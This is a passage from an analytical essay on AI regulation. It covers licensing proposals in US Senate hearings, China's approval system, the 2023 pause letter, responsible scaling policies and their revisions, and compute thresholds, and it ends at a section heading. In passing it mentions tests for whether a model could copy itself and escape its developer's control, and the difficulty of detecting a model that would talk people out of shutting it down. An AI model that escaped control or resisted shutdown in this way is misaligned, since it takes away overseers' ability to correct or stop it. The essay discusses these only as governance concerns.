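Altman's proposal grew firmer as senators questioned him. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), had suggested "licensing or registration requirements", and registration can mean just filling in a form. In the hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away.

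When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific rules, Altman listed three:

1. A new agency "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence.
2. A model has to pass set tests before deployment. One would check whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.
3. Independent experts audit whether the model meets the standards.

Altman did not intend the licence to cover the products OpenAI was then selling. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or changing what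 people believe. Including the ability to change beliefs fits badly with his exemption for current models, since he had told the same hearing that their power to persuade voters was among his greatest concerns.

Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before a product reached 100 million people, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Graham pressed her, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence. She also warned against failing to hold companies accountable for "the harms that they're causing today". As her warning suggests, even a request for regulation can narrow the options considered, because senators who spend their time on a permit for future models may spend less on the models already in use.

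### Promises in July, a licensing body in September

Two months later, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing, as Altman's plan had, but no pass mark, permit or agency. The White House could not have created a general licensing system without Congress, and the commitments were only a stopgap. The absence of licensing from them is therefore poor evidence that anyone had dropped the idea by July.

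Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 eventual signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting trained models against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Nobody had set up a way to check, whereas a licensing agency could have asked to see the evidence in private.

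In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the May hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, released a legislative framework. The framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. The senators included strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to reduce regulatory capture.

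The framework was broader than Altman's plan because it named GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It was also vaguer. The heading refers to licensing, but the sentence under it requires registration, and the text does not specify whether the body could block a particular model's release.

Ossoff raised this problem on 12 September, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling it or using it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor, answered that "mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy". He compared a future model, which he called GPT-12, to a new Boeing aircraft, which the aviation authority must certify before an airline can fly it. Developers might also have to tell an authority when a training run began and ended, but they wouldn't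 need permission to start one.

| Proposal | What would need a licence | When | Models then on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Models above a threshold of capability, or of computing power if that proved easier | Before development and before release | Exempt |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Companies making advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Not stated, though testing must precede deployment | Covered, with GPT-4 as the example |
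| Smith, September 2023 | The most advanced models and the highest-risk applications | Before deployment | Not stated |

Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and wanted it alongside the July commitments. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. In September 2023, two large companies and the leaders of the relevant subcommittee all still supported some form of licence, but no law resulted.

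### The reversal of May 2025

Altman returned to Congress on 8 May 2025 to testify at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). A different committee had held the 2023 hearing, under a chairman from the other party. The Commerce Committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), said the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said that would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) compared this answer with his endorsement of licensing two years earlier.

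Cruz's comparison was inaccurate because the EU doesn't require prior approval for the models at issue. His wording also lets a charitable reader argue that Altman was rejecting a clumsy version of licensing and not his own narrow one. But Altman had himself proposed a form of prior approval in 2023, when he told senators that models should have to pass tests before deployment and that an agency should be in charge of licensing.

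Altman had changed his position on standards as well as licensing. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether the industry needed help with standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that can't approve or ban anything. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith of Microsoft and the witnesses from AMD and CoreWeave all said yes, though Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) describes all four executives as urging a hands-off approach.

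The politics in the Senate had changed as much as Altman's position. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* describes a chairman who thought even testing regimes were at best unnecessary and called guidance documents "something out of Orwell". Goldman (2025) found most of the lawmakers friendly and deferential in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

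The company seems to have adapted to the policy options on offer more than it shaped them. A committee chair picks the subject, invites the witnesses and speaks first, and in 2025 the chair had defined the problem as a race with China before any executive testified. The transcripts can't show whether AI companies had helped persuade him of that beforehand.

### Three objections and the replies to them

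Opponents of licensing often say it protects incumbents. R Street Institute makes this case with the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed legal competition. In AI, safety campaigners supply the moral argument and large developers stand to profit, because they can easily afford paperwork that could put a start-up out of business. R Street Institute adds that incumbents have a motive to seek protection, because the lead in AI has passed between five or six companies and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

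Altman replied in 2023 that the burden should fall on the leading companies: "The regulatory pressure should be on us. It should be on Google." OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, and a company with that budget can afford a safety review. But smaller companies will stay exempt only if officials keep raising the threshold, because a fixed number of computing operations will cover more of them as chips get cheaper. The R Street Institute would prefer that private bodies, such as insurers and rating agencies, compete to set the rules. But a rating agency may be paid by the company it rates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees.

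Others fear for open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. A developer can't recall those copies or watch how people use them, so it could struggle to meet licence conditions such as incident reporting, which suit companies that run their models as a service. Revoking a licence also does little once the model is on thousands of computers. For a group of volunteers or academics, a licensing requirement could therefore amount to a ban. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the September hearing that even a very large model fits on a big USB drive, and warned that "if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else". Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, so it had a commercial interest in keeping the number of developers high.

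Supporters answer that if nobody can undo a release, models should be checked beforehand, and that a high threshold would exempt most open models. This answer is weaker for small, specialised models. Smith imagined a university model that did only four things well but could be used to create a dangerous virus. A threshold based on computing power would miss that model, and catching it with a threshold based on capabilities would mean that universities had to apply for licences too.

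The hardest objection to licensing is that officials would have to judge whether a general-purpose model is safe, and there is no agreed test for that yet. Drug regulators, by contrast, can check whether a drug lowers blood pressure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a licensing system would first need definitions of its key elements. Blumenthal, who wanted an agency, warned that companies "will run circles around" it if it lacks enough scientific expertise. Without a test or that expertise, officials might refuse harmless models, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence.

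Marcus suggested that developers, like drug companies, should have to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and that outside scientists should review their argument. Supporters of licensing can also point out that the voluntary codes rely on the same immature tests. If a test is too crude to justify an official's refusal, it is also too crude to justify a company's decision to release. The remaining disagreement is over whether it is worse to mistakenly deprive people of a useful product or to mistakenly release one that may injure them. The answer depends on how dangerous the models are, and disagreement about licensing usually begins with disagreement about that.

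Some critics thought licensing was too weak. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the September hearing that companies turn audits and certifications into box-checking, and that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all. In May, Hawley had doubted that any agency would stay independent of the industry, and preferred to let injured people sue.

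### When both positions count as capture

Critics can say that OpenAI wants to keep out competitors if it supports a licence, and that it wants to escape control if it opposes one. Someone who accepts both arguments without further evidence is no longer testing the idea of regulatory capture, because they will find it whatever the company does.

The two motives predict different behaviour, however. A company that wants protection from competitors should ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and small companies should be the ones objecting. It should also keep asking after politicians stop demanding regulation, because the protection is still worth having. A company that wants to avoid control should support a licence in general terms, resist specific versions that cover its own products, and drop the idea once that demand ends.

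Altman's record fits the second pattern better. His 2023 plan exempted current products. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. His support for licensing also fell between 2023 and 2025, even though the models moved closer to the capabilities he had said would justify a licence.

Altman may have had honest reasons for changing his position on licensing. In 2023 he had already named slowing America down relative to China as a danger of regulation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong competing model in January 2025. He may also have trusted the new administration less with the power to license. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, told the 2023 hearing that Altman's fears seemed sincere. Internal emails would be better evidence, as would records of what OpenAI's lobbyists told Senate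 staff about the September framework. If the lobbyists praised licensing in public while asking for GPT-4's removal from the text, that would suggest OpenAI wanted to avoid being regulated. If they asked for costly conditions on smaller developers, that would suggest it wanted protection from competition.

### China's approval system

China introduced something close to a licence while American senators were still discussing one. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public, and any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The process has three main steps:

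1. The company checks its training data and its model against a technical standard, which lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. It must write at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that the standard says it should refuse.
2. The provincial office of the regulator reviews the results and can put its own questions to the model.
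3. The national office decides whether to accept the filing. If it does, the service gets a number and joins a public list.

A company can't open its service to the public until the regulator accepts its filing, so "filing" means more than giving notice. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

Chinese companies influenced the wording of the rules. The first draft, of April 2023, required training data and output to be accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. Companies and academics objected that nobody could guarantee accuracy. The July version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy, drops the three-month deadline and exempts research and internal business tools. Chinese technology companies also belong to the committee that writes the technical standards. However, the July version kept the security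 assessment. The regulator had required similar assessments of influential online services since 2018. Without new rules, Chinese companies would still have needed approval, so they could bargain only over its terms, whereas American companies would have needed no licence.

China's approval system is some evidence against the claim that requiring approval must end competition. Start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax were among the first to be approved, alongside Baidu. Open models have also flourished in China, partly because the rules apply to public services and not to publishing model parameters. But the process can be slow and opaque. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that one company failed its first review without a clear explanation and took months to complete the process.

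China's example is weaker evidence of whether officials can judge the dangers that Altman described. The Chinese tests mostly examine a model's answers, especially about politics, and the state already knows which answers it wants. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon is much harder. The First Amendment would forbid an American agency to copy the political tests, and companies that the agency turned down would go to court. Approval before release is still compatible with the American system, since officials already approve drugs and aircraft, but they would need tests for AI that are as good as their tests for those products.

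### The four questions applied to licensing

Licensing was under active discussion. A leading developer proposed it, Microsoft backed it, and the two senators in charge of the subcommittee put it first in their framework.

Licensing met different objections in 2023 and 2025. In 2023 IBM opposed a new agency, and Nvidia argued for regulating the use of models instead of their creation. Free-market groups feared that a licence would protect incumbents. By 2025 the main opponents in the Senate hearing room were the chairman and Altman, who mainly cited competition with China. Dally's remark about models moving elsewhere is the closest thing to a threat in the hearings, though he was predicting what others would do.

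Licensing gave way first to voluntary promises and later to disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill of March 2026 would make the largest developers publish information about how they train their models. The industry had asked for a single federal transparency rule in place of several state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that six members of Congress released a draft in June that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Since the 2023 hearings, the question had moved from whether a model was safe enough to release to how developers could avoid conflicting rules. Capture through framing would produce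 this kind of shift, but Cruz's part in it is better documented than any company's.

Licensing lost priority in 2025, but neither the industry nor Congress ruled it out permanently, and proposals have returned in narrower forms. In spring 2024, four senators proposed federal oversight of only the largest and most advanced models (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025, four months after Altman's "disastrous" remark. Their bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The threshold is 10^26 computing operations, and the fine is $1 million for each day a model operates without clearance (Nextgov, *Senators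 propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In 2026, Anthropic also called for the government to have the power to block releases.

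## Pauses: from the 2023 open letter to the Seoul thresholds

Altman himself proposed a licence, but the demand for a pause came mostly from outside the leading developers. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer stopped. Fourteen months later, in Seoul, developers instead promised to halt under conditions each would define for itself.

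### The terms of the letter

The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose one. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that people could also keep using products already on the market.

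The letter also included several options that the later codes lack. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked for new regulators, a certification system, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind the most advanced models grew. The signatories quoted this statement and said that point had come.

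The demand had gaps, however. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it used for GPT-4, so other labs had no agreed way of telling whether a new model was more powerful. The letter included no method for checking that a lab had stopped, and it didn't specify who would decide that the protocols were good enough for training to resume.

### How a conditional halt works

A frontier safety framework replaces the date on which everyone stops with a condition under which one company would. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy, "scaling" being the field's word for making models more capable. A week later METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy, in its view, has five parts:

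1. Limits: the developer names the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue with its present safeguards.
2. Protections: it works out which safeguards it needs to contain a catastrophe.
3. Evaluation: it tests its models often enough to catch early warning signs.
4. Response: if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't quickly catch up, the developer pauses further improvements until they do.
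5. Accountability: outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word, and it doesn't change the policy hastily or in secret.

Suppose tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would then need to prevent every user, including its own staff, from getting that help. If it couldn't, METR would have it let no one use the model, even inside the company. The developer would also need to protect the model's trained parameters from thieves, who could remove the restrictions. If its security were too weak for that, it should stop building models with this ability until the security improved.

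The mechanism depends on the tests. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, wrote that developers can measure what a model could do if it tried, given careful engineering, but that nobody yet knew how to measure reliably what a model would try to do, such as whether it would ever talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies for these tests, and to stop scaling if they reached the most dangerous models before researchers had filled it.

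METR also suggested that a developer might continue rather than pause if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

### Who decides: Bletchley and Seoul

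The British government adopted the idea within weeks. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers for their safety policies, and the government published the replies on 27 October, days before it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". On the same day the government released a paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes companies setting thresholds in advance, attaching safeguards to each, and "being prepared to pause development or deployment" if the safeguards weren't in place. According to the press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, officials meant the paper to inform the talks at Bletchley. Seven months after the letter, the pause was on a government's agenda as something for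 companies to prepare for.

In Seoul the companies moved from preparations to commitments. Under the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would continue with a risky model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", which leaves the assessment to the companies themselves. At the same summit, 27 governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Shared thresholds could have taken the most important term of the commitment out of the companies' control, but none of the later codes contains any.

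| | Open letter, March 2023 | METR's template, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All labs | One developer | One company |
| Where the line is | At GPT-4 | At dangerous capabilities that the developer names | At thresholds that the company sets, with outside input "as appropriate" |
| Who tests for danger | Nobody needs to | The developer, with room for outside criticism | The company, which considers outside evaluations as appropriate |
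| Who decides that a model has crossed the line | Not specified | The developer | The company |
| What ends the halt | Audited protocols shared by the whole industry | Better safeguards at that developer | Safeguards that bring the risk below the threshold |

Under the Seoul commitments, a company can avoid a halt by setting its threshold high, choosing an easy test, or interpreting an unclear result in its own favor. It can do all of these in good faith. The letter's fixed limit leaves less room for judgment, but it would have stopped harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

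### The argument of October 2023

The people who argued about scaling policies that October mostly agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They disagreed about what to ask governments for and openly discussed how each request would frame the problem.

Hubinger thought that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into scaling policies. He called the existing campaign nebulous and claimed that nobody liked the idea of a six-month pause. He argued that companies would accept limits on models they hadn't built yet more readily than they would give up revenue now. Once most companies had accepted, he expected governments, which he thought were good at dealing with a reckless minority, to make the rest comply.

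Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind these policies, defended them more cautiously in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He didn't regard them as a substitute for law, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made law harder to pass. He estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold. He conceded that people could reasonably object to the word "responsible" if a private company still imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone.

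Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause now, including production of the most useful chips, and that a series of pauses might need to last decades. He supported scaling policies because people who thought the danger remote or exaggerated could support them too, which might produce a broad consensus that some conditions would justify stopping. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

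Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in Europe, replied on 25 October with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that risk management in established industries starts with deciding how much risk is acceptable, preferably as a number. For example, American nuclear regulators require that a reactor design's calculated rate of core damage be no higher than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy described one kind of accident as "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the accident happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

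Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it rules out, before a company has run any tests, the possibility that the responsible choice is not to scale. He wanted to call the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and attach a notice that governments shouldn't adopt them as law. He called METR's exit the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that its rivals are worse, which every company believes. Akash Wasil, another critic, summed up what he took to be the companies' message as "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time", but he wasn't convinced that anyone was diluting the debate on purpose.

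METR edited its page the day after Campos's essay appeared. Readers had worried that the page would seem to present scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. In the revised version, METR says it doesn't intend the policies to replace regulation "now or in the future". An organisation trying to use the policies to prevent regulation would have had little reason to add that sentence.

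Hubinger agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought their real disagreement was about whether passing a weak version into law would make a stronger one easier to pass later. Hubinger thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new occasions to act. Campos thought there was too little time for that.

### How the predictions turned out

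Hubinger was right that companies would adopt the policies. By March 2025 twelve had done so, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to METR (2025). He was partly right about governments. The EU built its code around similar frameworks, and California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to have one and follow it. But Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. The EU code's rule on unacceptable risks arguably does require a pause, though signatories apply it to themselves.

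The policies also changed what at least one company did. Karnofsky believes that a written target led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it otherwise would have, because the work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It took this precaution under a voluntary policy and at some commercial cost, which counts in favour of the people who defended such policies.

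The same episode exposed a flaw in the mechanism. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky decided he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Without such a threshold, a company that stops because of its own test results will probably look alarmist.

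Campos had doubted the promise that companies would tighten the policies over time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows changes in both directions. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, a rule much like one that Christiano had singled out for praise. In May, the month it switched on the stronger protections, it decided that their security standard needn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. For instance, testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

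The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's original policy had required it "to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the requirement to keep catastrophic risk low, whatever rivals do, to the recommendations. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

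Karnofsky's more specific reason was that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds for which people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, and he didn't think Anthropic should do either. The company removed the condition when it could foresee that the condition might soon apply.

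Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the model is safe, and Anthropic hasn't yet done the same. If it is racing against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most, it promises only to consider a pause seriously. The chief executive and another company officer decide whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, the board and a trust that oversees the company must also approve.

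This is close to what Campos predicted, because the white knight clause was an exception and is now the general rule. But some of METR's original conditions remain. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks, and if it goes ahead because of competitors, it must publish its reasoning and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and METR's 2023 page supports him, since it included an exit clause and called for regulation. But he also wishes Anthropic's first policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause, and the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

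OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it gave itself the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided that it announced the change and judged that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The Seoul text has no such exception, but a company that sets its own thresholds can still avoid breaching the text by deciding that a risk is tolerable when others are already imposing it.

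### The case for leaving a pause out

Enforcement is the most practical difficulty. A ban on large training runs would leave developers free to improve existing models, find more efficient methods and stockpile chips. When the ban ended, they could immediately train far larger models, and progress might be faster and the race more intense than without a ban. Christiano and Karnofsky both took this possibility seriously. One reader of Christiano's essay replied that the research group AI Impacts had looked for historical examples of such a surge and found none.

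Karnofsky thought an American law against training runs larger than current ones would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no foreign partners, if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could put a limit on the risks. He thought an executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgment, but they show that someone who feared a badly designed pause could still favour a domestic one.

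If only Western countries paused, research might move to places with laxer rules. The letter's signatories tried to meet this objection by insisting that the pause include all key actors, which made their proposal safer but much harder to achieve. Anthropic's 2026 argument against a company stopping alone is strong, but it doesn't count against an agreement to stop together. Anthropic also now says that outside bodies should probably judge the safety of all frontier developers. Yet none of the six codes contains a procedure for a joint halt, even one that would apply only if every large developer accepted it. Campos suggested such a conditional promise in 2023.

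A pause would also delay benefits. METR expected models that could help to make biological weapons to be very useful for medical research too. A conditional pause delays these benefits only when a test finds danger, whereas a general one delays them regardless. Supporters of the letter could answer that it left existing products on sale and encouraged work on making them more accurate and reliable. They could add that a delayed medicine still arrives, while extinction is permanent. But some patients would die during the delay, so the strength of this reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and estimates vary enormously. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by AI with the wrong goals between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon.

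### A prohibition with a condition attached

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last at least until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter. The totals show that the demand had survived and that the institute had become better at collecting signatures, but they don't measure how popular a prohibition would be, because people who sign petitions aren't a representative sample of the public.

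The new wording addresses Hubinger's complaint that people who want a pause never say what would end it. Like a scaling policy, it sets a condition, but scientists and the public decide whether that condition is met. It also concerns a type of system that doesn't exist yet, so companies could keep selling and improving what they have. None of the codes published since includes the prohibition.

### Was the pause kept off the menu?

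People were publicly discussing the pause before the first codes appeared, but it had fewer powerful supporters than licensing did. Two senators put a licence at the top of their framework, whereas the letter's backers had no comparable plan before a legislature. This gives some support to the pluralists' objection that a proposal can fail because most decision-makers don't want it.

Developers had obvious reasons to oppose a pause, but no company needed to threaten anyone into arguing against it. The most careful arguments against demanding a pause came from people who feared AI as much as the letter's signatories did. Several of them disclosed ties to Anthropic, through a job or a marriage. Those ties are a reason to check their arguments, which rest mainly on the real difficulties of enforcing a pause and winning political support for one.

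A promise to stop under set conditions replaced the call for a pause and changed how the danger was defined. The letter's signatories had described an "out-of-control race" between labs. In the scaling policies, the danger is a particular ability in a particular model, which a company can test for and guard against. This is what capture through framing would look like, and it suited developers because they could continue to build. However, there is no evidence that they intended this, and METR's correction of its own page suggests they did not.

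The policies may have displaced the pause more by keeping its likely supporters busy than by persuading ministers. In the discussion under Karnofsky's 2026 essay, one critic guessed that around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans built on conditional commitments, though another participant thought this was an overstatement. If the guess is even roughly right, the pause lost what Schattschneider called the conflict of conflicts, the contest over which issues get fought over, among the people most inclined to campaign for it.

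Calls for a pause continued outside the codes, but the codes of 2026 no longer included the promise to halt. By early that year, the problem the letter's signatories had described had returned. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Later in 2026, developers proposed slowing down together, though not stopping.

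## Compute limits: from caps on training to triggers for reporting

The signatories of the 2023 letter set their limit at GPT-4 but had no unit for measuring it, though computing power could have served as one. By the end of 2023, the US government had written a threshold for computing operations into its rules, but used it only to decide which developers had to file reports.

### Counting the operations

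Training compute is the total number of basic calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that chips perform while a developer trains a model. There are two ways to estimate it:

1. **From the model.** In most language models, each active parameter takes part in about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or roughly 5 × 10^25.
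2. **From the hardware.** Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. About 16,000 of these chips would finish the same run in three months.

A regulator can work out how much compute a training run will use from the developer's plans before training begins, whereas a test for dangerous abilities needs a model to test. Large runs are also hard to hide, because they take thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. A high threshold exempts small developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that regulating training made sense when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations and the results defined the frontier.

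### The same number as a trigger and as a ceiling

The compute thresholds in recent American and European rules trigger duties but do not cap training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, uses the 10^26 threshold and requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, among other things. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes.

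The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap the compute used to train AI models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The ban might last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

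The ceiling is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Some freely available models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Suppose a company plans the model from the example above, at 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Regime | Where the line is | Where the model falls | What follows |
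|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Five times above | The company notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces its risks and reports serious incidents. It may argue that the model carries no systemic risk. |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Half the line | The model isn't a "frontier model" under the law. It would become one if the company spent more than another 5 × 10^25 operations on later training. |
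| Draft agreement | 10^24 | Fifty times above | The company may not train it. |

California could lower its compute threshold for reporting a thousandfold, and companies could still train the same models. Moving the threshold changes who files reports, which may be worth campaigning for, but it doesn't reopen the question of whether some training runs should be illegal.

### How the coalition would check

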